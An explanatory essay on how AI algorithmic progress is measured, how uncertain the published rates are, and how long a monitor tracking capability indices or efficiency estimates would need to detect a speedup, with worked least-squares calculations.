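# Detecting a speedup in AI algorithmic progress: how long it takes and what data would help

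## Algorithmic progress and what would count as a speedup

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computing power needed to train an AI model to a given level of capability. Researchers measure this training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that the chips carry out during training. Suppose a developer needs 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model that can pass a certain set of tests, and a year later a rival needs only a third as much, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, to train one that passes the same tests. Algorithmic efficiency has then tripled. The rival can use less compute, or use the full 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model that would have needed 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the earlier methods. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calls that larger figure the "effective compute", which is actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency.

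Algorithmic progress includes better training data as well as better algorithms, and the data may account for most of the gain, so the term is a little misleading, as Epoch AI concedes. An extreme case is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger language model BERT, using 3% of the compute that went into training BERT. The larger model has to be trained first, so an estimate of the general rate of progress depends partly on whether the sample includes distilled models.

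*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) expresses the definition as C = k ln F + b. C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k sets how much capability rises when compute grows by a given factor, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb while k stays the same, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The paper's average k, from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, is 0.168, so the threefold fall in the example corresponds to a rise in b of about 0.185 on the paper's capability scale.

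Treating k as constant is a strong assumption. Epoch AI cites experiments in which the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. When gains grow with scale like this, a developer who just trains bigger models with last year's methods will seem to make algorithmic progress.

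### Annual factors, doubling times and slopes

Authors state the same rate in several forms. If efficiency multiplies by A every year, its natural logarithm plotted against time in years is a straight line with slope ln A. The doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln A. For A = 3, the slope is ln 3 = 1.10 a year and the doubling time is about 7.6 months. In base-10 logarithms, the slope is 0.48 a year.

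A total improvement can also be converted into a doubling time. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, cite an OpenAI finding that the compute needed to train an image recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. That is about five and a half doublings of efficiency in a little over seven years, or one every 16 months.

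| Annual factor | Doubling time | Slope (natural log, per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 16 months | 0.52 |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 1.10 |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 1.79 |
| 9 | 3.8 months | 2.20 |

A speedup multiplies the slope and not the annual factor, which is easy to get wrong. If progress at 3 times a year doubles its pace, the new rate is 9 times a year, since two threefold gains now fit into twelve months. Going from 3 to 6 times a year is a speedup of only about 1.6. (Three is a round number for the sake of the arithmetic; the published estimates that Epoch AI collected run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year.)

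### The ECI and the time horizon

Anyone monitoring algorithmic efficiency has to infer it from the release dates and test results of successive models. Two measures in particular turn these results into a trend.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Epoch AI works out which benchmarks are harder by using models that were tested on several of them. It gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty and a slope, choosing the values that best reproduce the scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope determines how fast the expected score rises with capability. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but a model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI, which has the steeper slope. Each model gets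 one number with a 90% interval, on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation does not use release dates or compute. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, because the size of one point depends on modelling assumptions. A step from 130 to 140 need not be the same improvement as one from 140 to 150, so a steeper trend in ECI may partly reflect how the scale was constructed.

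The time horizon comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the calculation uses human working times and model success rates on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve relating the chance of success to human working time and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% (or 80%, for a stricter version). For GPT-5 the 50% figure is about 2 hours 17 minutes. This measures task difficulty, not how long GPT-5 works alone. Nor does it mean that GPT-5 has a 50% chance of success on every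 task of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The two measures agree reasonably well. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores of the ECI type predict the logarithm of the time horizon, with an R² of 0.85, so steady growth in the score corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. On their original scale, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, which implies that the time horizon grows by a factor of about 7.6 a year, or doubles roughly every four months. This is the doubling time of task length, not of algorithmic efficiency. Both measures also rise when developers use more compute, so an upward bend in either trend is evidence of faster capability growth, but it is evidence of faster algorithmic progress only after a correction for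 compute.

### Jump, trend break and rising growth rate

People use "speedup" for at least three different events. The first is a one-off jump, where a new method raises capability once and progress then resumes at its old pace. After a jump worth four months of progress, the field stays four months ahead of the old schedule. The second is a trend break, where progress shifts to a new steady rate. If the rate doubles, the field gains an extra month on the old schedule every month. The third is a growth rate that keeps rising, so the field gains more on the old schedule each month than it did the month before.

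Real cases mix these. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with other models. It found both a jump and a trend two to three times as steep for the reasoning models.

In the first months, the shapes are hard to tell apart even without noise. Suppose an index on an ECI-like scale stands at 150 and has been rising by one point a month. The jump adds four points just after month 0. The trend break doubles the pace to two points a month. In the rising case, the pace starts at one point a month and increases by a sixth of a point every month, so it has doubled by month 6 and tripled by month 12.

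| Month | No change | Jump | Trend break | Rising rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 3 | 153 | 157 | 156 | 153.8 |
| 6 | 156 | 160 | 162 | 159 |
| 12 | 162 | 166 | 174 | 174 |
| 18 | 168 | 172 | 186 | 195 |

At month 3 the jump looks like the largest of the changes. A line drawn from month 0 would show a pace of 2.3 points a month, faster than in the series where the pace really doubled, even though the jump left the underlying pace unchanged. By month 6 all three altered series are within three points of each other. The trend break and the rising rate stay within three points of each other throughout the first year and coincide at month 12. At month 18 they are nine points apart.

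Three points is a small difference on this scale. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the 90% interval for a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, runs from 151.5 to 158.4. New data also arrive less than once a month. On a list by Epoch AI, the record-setting models without reasoning training came about seven weeks apart between May 2024 and February 2025, which works out to about four data points in half a year.

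More data helps, but it may not settle the shape of a speedup. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the record up to spring 2026, including a straight line, a line with a single bend, an exponential and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Other curves clearly beat the straight line on three of four capability measures. But several of the accelerating curves predicted later models about equally well, and Epoch AI declined to name a precise growth rate. The finding that capability growth sped up was therefore much firmer than any account of the curve's shape, which forecasts depend on.

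### Why monitors want to know, and why the news comes late

People are interested in the rate of algorithmic progress largely because AI may take over AI research. Eth and Davidson describe a loop in which AI systems find software improvements that produce more capable systems, which then find further improvements, all on the same stock of chips. They think systems that fully automate the research could produce dramatically better successors within months. But the easy discoveries are made first, a fixed supply of compute limits how many experiments can run at once, and training a new model can take months. Eth and Davidson think these obstacles would slow the process, but that developers could plausibly work around them. Epoch AI is less sure, because if software gains appear only at larger scale, progress would still depend on the supply of compute.

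Monitors have reason to track the rate of progress even if that argument remains unsettled. Safety tests, security measures and legislation take calendar time, and if capabilities advance twice as fast, there is half as much time to prepare them for a given level of capability. Rules based on training compute also become outdated sooner. A rule that applied from 10²⁵ FLOP upwards would cover the first model in the opening example but miss an equally capable model trained a year later with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the pace doubled, that later model would need only 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Eth and Davidson therefore call for monitoring companies' research progress and the models they use internally.

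Governments and independent institutes have the most obvious need for such monitoring because they lack routine access to developers' internal data. Developers also have their own reasons for it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has set itself an early warning threshold of two years' progress in one, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models of July 2026 had already crossed it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the rate of progress "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. He added that outsiders struggle to gauge the rate because most of the research happens inside the leading companies.

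The detection lag is the time between the start of a speedup and when a monitor can report it at a stated error rate. It has two parts. One is the wait for data to reach the monitor. After training a model, a developer may use it internally for months before releasing it, or may never release it. Testing then takes more time. METR says a time horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and it warns of significant gaps before publication. It also skips some models, and its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a figure. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so even if the strongest models are tested promptly, the results may not be usable.

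Special access can shorten this wait. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and appeared on 5 November. It included three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers outside METR received the conclusions without much of the evidence behind them. Missing models can change the apparent shape of a trend as well as its timing. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that develops its own successors), the public models alone are consistent with Anthropic's Mythos being a single step up and the pace otherwise staying the same, but the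 internal models rule this out.

The other part of the lag is the time it takes to gather enough data to distinguish a speedup from noise. This delay would remain even if every developer published every score on the day training ended. Suppose, for the trend break in the table, that individual models typically score three points above or below the trend line. After three months, the doubled pace has added three points to what the old pace would have given. A single model could score that far above the old trend by chance, so the monitor has to wait for more models and for the gap to widen.

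The delay before data arrive adds to the time needed to gather enough of them, and faster progress continues meanwhile. If data arrive three months late and detecting a speedup takes six months of data, the report comes nine months after the speedup begins. If the pace has doubled, capabilities will by then have advanced as far as they would have in eighteen months at the old pace.

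## How uncertain the published rates are

A monitor needs some idea of the old pace of algorithmic progress to recognise that it has doubled. Researchers have published many estimates since 2020, with central values ranging from 1.7-fold to about 60-fold progress per year. Most also have a wide 95% interval. Such an interval should contain the true value in 95 cases out of 100 if the statistical model is right, so it doesn't account for error in the model itself.

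### Image recognition and early language models

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured the 44-fold gain in image recognition mentioned earlier. They compared AlexNet, the best image recognition network of 2012, with about a dozen later designs, most of which they retrained from public code. For each design, they counted the FLOP needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed the least, and its result gives the 16-month doubling time.

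They gave no interval for this figure, but they reported how much small choices could change it. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images. If its creators had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold and the doubling time about 18 months. The choice of task mattered more. In machine translation, the compute needed for a fixed quality fell 61-fold in three years, which is a doubling time of six months.

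Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted an equation to published results for more than a hundred image recognition models, instead of using a fixed target. In the equation, accuracy depends on compute, the amount of training data and the year. The doubling time is how long algorithmic progress takes to add as much effective compute as doubling actual compute would. They estimated it at 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.40 months. That is equivalent to effective compute growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, with a range from 1.4 to 10.

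The interval is wide mainly because the dataset is small. Very different values for the equation's parameters fitted the data almost equally well, and Erdil and Besiroglu had to add assumptions about plausible values to keep the fit stable. The estimated rate also depends on the accuracy target. In the fitted equation, the compute needed halves every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and every 0.67 months, or about 20 days, for 88%. Early methods could reach 60% with a bit more compute but would have needed enormous amounts to reach 88%, so nearly all of the improvement at 88% counts as algorithmic. Hernandez and Brown's target, AlexNet's accuracy, is easy by later standards, which helps explain why they found slower progress.

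Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, took the same approach to text. They used about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 with results on three standard collections of text. They started from a known scaling law, in which prediction error falls as a model gets more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and more training data, and modeled better methods as exponential growth in the effective amounts of both. If effective parameters double every T₁ months and effective data every T₂ months, effective compute doubles every 1/(1/T₁ + 1/T₂) months. They estimated this doubling time at 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. That corresponds to effective compute growing by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range from 1.8 to 6.3. The fast end of the interval is more than three times the pace of the slow end, so a rate near the slow end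 could double and still be inside the interval.

The published rates are uncertain partly because data are sparse before 2017. A harder problem is that developers introduced better methods and bigger training runs at the same time, which makes their separate effects difficult to estimate. The choice of equation also adds uncertainty. Ho and colleagues tried around 90 versions, and pooling the ten best gave a median doubling time of 7.8 months, with an interval from 1.5 to 17.6 months. A doubling time of 1.5 months means growth of 256 times a year. Epoch AI gives an interval for the study of 1.5 to 64 times a year, recalculated on updated data. It also reports an objection from the economist Parker Whitfill that the equation assumes all developers have equally good methods on any given date. Correcting for this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

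### Time horizons and capability scores

The 2024 study deliberately left out post-training, which covers the fine-tuning and reasoning training that follow a model's main training run. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked from METR's time horizons, which do reflect it. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, so that

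growth of time horizon = ε × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency).

Each growth rate is a slope in natural logarithms, and ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when compute rises by 1%. Algorithmic progress is the growth rate of the time horizon divided by ε, minus the growth rate of compute. The estimate is 1.265 a year, or a factor of about 3.5 a year. The 95% interval runs from 0.667 to 3.614, or factors of roughly 2 to 37 a year.

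The weak point is ε. To estimate it, Whitfill and colleagues needed families whose models differ in compute but share the same methods. They had two, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and estimated ε at about 0.454. For example, if the time horizon doubles every seven months and compute grows fourfold a year, algorithmic progress is 3.4 times a year with ε at 0.454, 2.2 times with ε at 0.55, and 7.5 times with ε at 0.35. Because the formula divides by ε, underestimating it changes the result much more than overestimating it by the same amount, which helps explain why the interval extends so far upwards.

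The December 2025 study by Ho and colleagues has the same structure but uses capability scores instead of time horizons. It uses the equation introduced earlier, C = k ln F + b, where b is the quality of the methods. They first estimated k from models that share the same algorithms and data. Only compute varies within such a family, so a line through the scores plotted against ln F has slope k. They then calculated b = C − k ln F for each model with a known training compute and measured how fast b rose among the models that set capability records. If capability grows by g a year and ln F by f, then b grows by g − kf. Dividing by k gives the slope of algorithmic progress, g/k − f.

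With k set to its average of 0.168, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives an annual factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But that average comes from only three families of four models each, and k differs from family to family.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Times a year, capability records | Times a year, most efficient models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 (2 to 10) | 8 (6 to 10) |
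| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 (1 to 10) | 4 (3 to 6) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 (7 to 50) | 30 (20 to 40) |

A low k raises the estimate in two ways. If extra compute adds little capability, better methods must account for more of the observed gain, so b rises faster. Matching each unit of b with compute alone would also take more FLOP.

The last column uses the models with the highest b at each date, whether or not they were the most capable. This "frontier of algorithmic quality" gives a central rate of 9 times a year. Ho and colleagues report ranges of 1 to 50 for the capability records and 3 to 40 for algorithmic quality. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest end of the three families' intervals, so it is not a 95% interval. Without LLaMA 3.1, the upper end of both ranges would be 10.

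Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to exclude it. Whitfill and colleagues mention that Meta trained every size of the model on the same body of text, which may account for the result. The larger versions had less data per parameter, so they may have gained less from their extra compute than they could have. The LLaMA 3.1 family is also one of the two used to estimate ε, so the estimates of 3.5 and 6 times a year are less independent than they look.

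Other estimation methods gave different rates from much the same data. When Ho and colleagues estimated k from all models at once, they got 0.22 and a rate of 3.5 times a year on the frontier of algorithmic quality, with an interval from 2.6 to 4.8. This rate is too low because later models have both more compute and better algorithms, so k includes some of the effect of the better algorithms. A simple regression of capability on compute and release date gave 20 times a year, with an interval from 7 to 40. The two intervals do not overlap, and neither includes the error from choosing the wrong method, which here is larger than the error they do include.

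### Catch-up and frontier progress

The fastest rate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. The paper estimates catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to repeat what another developer has already achieved. For each of several capability levels, it takes the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the level with less training compute than any earlier model had, and fits a line to their compute over time. The median line falls 16-fold a year. An average using weights the author chose by judgement falls about 60-fold a year.

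Many of these lines are based on only a few models, and Epoch AI points out that one line implies a rate of 30,000 times a year. MIRI expected a rate of 20 times for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200, which is more cautious than its paper's title suggests.

Frontier progress is the contribution of better methods to the most capable systems. Measuring it directly would require using the old methods to train a model that matches today's best, to see how much compute they need. Nobody does this because it would cost too much, so researchers extrapolate from smaller models.

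Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress because followers can train on the outputs of a stronger model and know that the capability is achievable. But it can also be slower. Hernandez and Brown argue that a measure like theirs, which starts when a capability first appears, misses the advances that made the capability possible. For example, they think scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, to the level of the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute. A monitor who compares a catch-up rate from one year with a frontier rate from another could therefore find a speedup or a slowdown that never happened.

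The catch-up rate also depends on how efficient the first model to reach a given level was. A critic of the MIRI analysis objected that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 drove its result. Many people think the developers of these models made up for less efficient methods with a great deal of compute. If so, almost any later model at the same level would look like a large advance. Removing the two models lowered the weighted average from 57× to 44× per year and left the median at 16×, and the critic accepted that they were not the main cause. The critic's broader complaint, that the results vary enormously with choices that should matter little, is harder to answer.

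Ho and colleagues give an extreme example of the same problem. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly, using about a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency rose fivefold every month, it would rise by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. The gap may well reflect a difference between two companies at one moment rather than progress over time.

In 2026 Epoch AI weighed most of these estimates and guessed that the rate is around 10× a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. It warned that this guess might change from one day to the next. The table below converts the doubling times and slopes in the main results to annual factors so that they can be compared.

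| Source | What it measures | Times a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute to match AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5 | 1.4 to 10 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons | 3.5 | 2 to 37 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability records | 6 | 1 to 50 (span of three intervals) |
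| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Most efficient models | 9 | 3 to 40 (span of three intervals) |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 (80%, forecast for the next year) |
| Epoch AI | Judgement from the literature | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |

The central values increase down the table, except for Epoch AI's guess in the last row. This increase is poor evidence that progress has sped up, because the later studies also define progress differently. They use different measures and count post-training, and one is about catch-up.

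### Gains that depend on scale

Most of these methods assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Epoch AI takes seriously the view that the proportion varies with scale, citing *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the source of the earlier comparison between the Transformer and the LSTM. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the total gain from the old LSTM to a modern Transformer is more than 20,000-fold. Most of that gain comes from the move to the Transformer and a later shift in the ratio of training data to parameters. The other innovations in the study contributed very little.

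On this view, much of the apparent progress from new ideas is the growing benefit of a few old ones. The Transformer's measured advantage grew about fourfold as compute grew 30-fold, so it rises roughly as compute to the power 0.42. For example, if training runs grow fourfold a year, that advantage rises about 1.8-fold a year even with no new inventions. If they grow eightfold a year, it rises 2.4-fold. An outside monitor would then record faster algorithmic progress, even though developers had only bought more chips.

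The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less than 10¹⁷ for the LSTM, so the 20,000-fold figure is an extrapolation across at least five orders of magnitude. The paper's annual rate at 10²³ FLOP is 2.23, well below Epoch AI's guess of 10. Epoch AI notes that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than gains from scale.

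The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues supports a weaker version of the claim. They estimated that the Transformer was equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in compute, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. The central estimate is about a fifth of all algorithmic gains over nine years, or nearly two years of average progress. If single advances can be that large, a long-run average may be a poor guide to progress in a normal year.

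### An uncertain rate and an uncertain change

To detect a speedup, a monitor only needs to know whether the later rate is higher than the earlier one, not the true rate. An error that affects both periods alike may therefore matter little. In the AlexNet experiment, for example, counting 62 training passes for AlexNet instead of 90 cuts the total gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. But the gain from GoogLeNet, a network that came soon after AlexNet, to EfficientNet is about tenfold either way, because that comparison doesn't use AlexNet's training compute.

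The uncertainty about k also cancels, though less completely. In the example below, capability first grows by 0.55 units a year, the rate that Ho and colleagues measured at the frontier in 2025. Its growth then rises by half, to 0.825 units a year, while compute grows fourfold a year throughout. The table shows what a monitor using the formula g/k − f would conclude with each family's k.

| k | Slope before (times a year) | Slope after (times a year) | Estimated speedup |
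|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.36 (3.9) | 2.74 (15) | 2.0 |
| 0.18 | 1.67 (5.3) | 3.20 (24) | 1.9 |
| 0.12 | 3.20 (24) | 5.49 (242) | 1.7 |

Someone monitoring progress cannot tell whether the old rate was 4 or 24 times a year, but all three values of k give a speedup of between 1.7 and 2.0. A change is therefore easier to notice than the wide intervals on published rates suggest.

The published rates do not show that a speedup is easy to notice, because the scatter among individual models remains even when shared errors cancel. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant pace because they had too little data to estimate each year separately, and they warn against concluding that the pace was constant. The 2024 study tested for a past speedup but describes the test as statistically underpowered.

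Errors that drift are more dangerous because they look like a change in pace in a before-and-after comparison. Ho and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers may have adopted more favourable ways of testing over time, though they doubted this could explain gains as large as those they found. Hidden compute could also cause drift. Developers can use large models to generate training data for new ones, but outsiders usually count only the final training run. If developers use more compute this way every year, efficiency will seem to improve faster than it does. A k that changes with scale would cause drift as well.

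Developers may also tune their models to popular benchmarks. To check for this, Ho and colleagues compared capability scores from benchmarks that leading developers publish results on with scores from other benchmarks. The first set gave scores 0.12 units higher, a gap small enough to be due to chance. If, again as an illustration, a gap of this size had opened within a single year, measured capability growth that year would rise from 0.55 to 0.67 units. With k at 0.18 and compute growth as before, the estimated slope would rise from 1.67 to 2.34, an apparent speedup by a factor of 1.4 with no change in the algorithms. Testing more models on the same benchmarks would not correct this, because the error raises all the recent scores.

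## How long a change in slope takes to show

Scatter among individual models delays detection, and the length of the delay can be calculated using least squares, the standard way of fitting a line to points. Least squares picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points.

### Fitting a line that bends

Suppose n models appear each year at even intervals. Each falls above or below the trend by a typical distance σ, independently of the others. The trend has a constant slope over a baseline of L years, then bends, without a jump, to a slope steeper by δ. Someone monitoring the trend knows the date of the bend, has T years of data since then, and wants to estimate δ.

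In the simplest case, the monitor knows the old trend exactly. A model released t years after the break should score δ × t above the old line. Dividing its measured height above the line by t gives an estimate of δ with a typical error of σ/t, so the estimate from a model released after a year has a quarter of the error of one from a model released after three months. Least squares weights each estimate by t². The weights of all the models since the break add up to about nT³/3, and the variance of the combined estimate (the square of its typical error) is σ² divided by that sum, or 3σ²/(nT³). Waiting twice as long cuts the variance to an eighth, because it doubles the number of models and quadruples their average weight.

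A real monitor has to estimate the old trend from the baseline, which adds to the error:

variance of the estimated δ = (3σ²/n) × (1/T + 1/L)³

Swapping T and L doesn't change the formula's result. The change is a difference between two slopes, so uncertainty about the old slope matters as much as uncertainty about the new one. With a very long baseline, 1/L is close to zero and the formula reduces to the simple case.

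The required lag also depends on how often the monitor is willing to be wrong. The standard error is the square root of the variance. For a false alarm rate of 5%, the monitor reports a speedup only if the estimate is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero, since scatter alone produces such a result in one case out of 20. If the true δ were exactly that large, the estimate would still fall short half the time. For a power of 80%, δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, which makes about 2.49 in total. Call this multiple z. Setting δ equal to z standard errors and solving for T gives, with a very long baseline,

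T₀ = (3z²σ² / (nδ²))^(1/3)

With a finite baseline, the condition becomes 1/T + 1/L = 1/T₀, so

T = T₀ × L / (L − T₀)

The lag grows without limit as the baseline length L shrinks towards T₀. If L is no longer than T₀, the monitor never reaches 80% power, however long the wait, because more data after the break reduce the uncertainty only in the new slope.

### A worked example on a capability index

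This example uses an index like the ECI that has been rising by 15 points a year. Record-setting models have come about seven weeks apart, so n = 8 is a reasonable round number. The scores that Ho and colleagues list for well-known models give a rough value for σ. Six of these models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, scored higher than every listed model before them. Their scores scatter around a straight line with a standard deviation of about 0.08 units, or roughly 2 points on the ECI scale. Six models are too few to estimate σ reliably, so σ = 2 is an assumption.

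| Speedup | Added slope (points a year) | Lag, very long baseline | Lag, 3-year baseline | Lag, 18-month baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 30 | 2.6 months | 2.8 months | 3.1 months |
| 2x | 15 | 4.1 months | 4.7 months | 5.4 months |
| 1.5x | 7.5 | 6.6 months | 8.1 months | 10.4 months |
| 1.3x | 4.5 | 9.3 months | 12.5 months | 19 months |

The formula treats releases as continuous, although only about three models appear in four months. Counting models one at a time gives nearly the same answer. If one comes out every month and a half, the power first exceeds 80% with the third model after the break, at four and a half months.

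The table covers changes in the slope of the index, which reflects growth in compute as well as better methods. By Ho and colleagues' figures, better methods account for about half of the yearly rise in capability. Doubling the rate of algorithmic progress would therefore make the slope only about 1.5 times as steep, a change that takes 10.4 months to detect with an 18-month baseline.

Detection time also depends on the slope before the change. Ho and colleagues estimated the slope before spring 2024 at 0.352 units a year, or about 8 to 10 points a year on the ECI scale. A doubling from that pace adds fewer points a month than a doubling from 15 points a year, so it would take five to six months to detect even with a very long baseline.

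The baseline is rarely very long, because it can only go back to the previous bend. Ho and colleagues date one bend to April 2024, so a monitor looking for another in October 2025 would have had 18 months of usable data. On the WeirdML V2 benchmark, Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. It found no acceleration, but warned that such a short record gives little power to detect one. In the example above, a one-year baseline would raise the lag to 6.3 months for a doubling and to more than three years for a 1.3x speedup.

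With about 60 models a year and a σ of 0.05 units, as in one of Ho and colleagues' simulation set-ups, the formula gives a lag of about two months for a doubling of the slope, near the low end of the two to three months they report. The example, with σ = 2 and n = 8, may be optimistic for a single company. After about a year of data, METR put Anthropic's new slope at 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express. The example's values would give a narrower interval.

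### A worked example on direct efficiency estimates

A monitor could instead track efficiency itself by estimating how much less compute each new model needed than an earlier model of the same capability. Suppose efficiency has been tripling every year and the pace then doubles. The slope in natural logarithms rises from 1.10 to 2.20, so δ is 1.10. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so this example uses n = 6.

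I assume a scatter of σ = 1, which means that the compute a model needs typically differs from the trend's prediction by a factor of 2.7 in either direction. This is plausible given the fivefold gap in compute between GPT-5 and Grok 4 mentioned earlier. That gap is 1.6 in natural logarithms, close to the standard deviation of 1.4 for the difference between two models that each have a scatter of 1.

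With these values, the lag is about 16 months with a very long baseline and 30 months with a three-year baseline. With an 18-month baseline, the lag is more than 15 years, so in practice the monitor would never detect the doubling.

Ho and colleagues tried estimating efficiency gains directly and got very unstable results. They sorted models into ten overlapping bands of capability, with 6 to 12 models in each, and measured how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach each band fell. It fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, depending on the band. The factor was 300 for the band from 1.3 to 1.6 on their capability scale but 10 for the band from 1.4 to 1.7, although the two overlap by two-thirds. They consider the method quite unreliable and used it only as a check on their main estimate.

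### How the lag scales

The two examples differ mainly in σ/δ, the time the extra progress takes to add up to one σ. It is 1.6 months for the index and almost 11 months for the efficiency estimates. T₀ is proportional to the two-thirds power of σ/δ and inversely proportional to the cube root of n.

Halving the scatter therefore shortens T₀ by 37%, and doubling the number of models shortens it by 21%. Halving T₀ only by adding models would require eight times as many. A slope change half as large takes 59% longer to detect.

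These rules understate the gains when the baseline is short, because a smaller T₀ also moves the monitor further from the point where detection becomes impossible. For the 1.3x speedup with an 18-month baseline, doubling the number of models a year shortens the lag by about a third, from 19 months to just over 12.

Requiring a stricter false alarm rate of 1% and a higher power of 90% raises z from 2.49 to 3.61, but T₀ grows by only 28%. A doubling on the index with a very long baseline then takes 5.3 months to show instead of 4.1.

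### What lengthens the lag

The formula assumes that the monitor knows when the break happened. In practice, monitors usually look for the date where a bend fits best, and scatter alone will often produce a convincing bend somewhere, so a test that allows for this search needs a higher threshold. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, explains why the standard tables do not apply. The date of the change appears in the model only if a change took place, so the test statistic does not follow the usual distribution when there was none.

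Andrews (2003), a correction published under the same title, gives thresholds for the squared test statistic. When a single quantity may have changed, the two-sided 5% threshold is 3.84 if the date of the change is known and 8.68 if the date is unknown but falls in the middle 70% of the data. The one-sided 5% test above corresponds to the two-sided 10% threshold, which is 7.12 for an unknown date, so the estimate has to exceed 2.67 standard errors instead of 1.645. This makes T₀ about 26% longer.

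That figure is only a rough guide, because the thresholds were not designed for data with a trend. Restricting the search to the middle 70% of the data also excludes the most recent data, which matters most for monitoring. With a three-year baseline, a break has to be more than six months old before it falls within the search range. By the simple formula, a doubling would already be detectable by then. Searching all but the first and last 5% of the data avoids most of this problem, but raises the threshold at the 5% significance level to 9.71.

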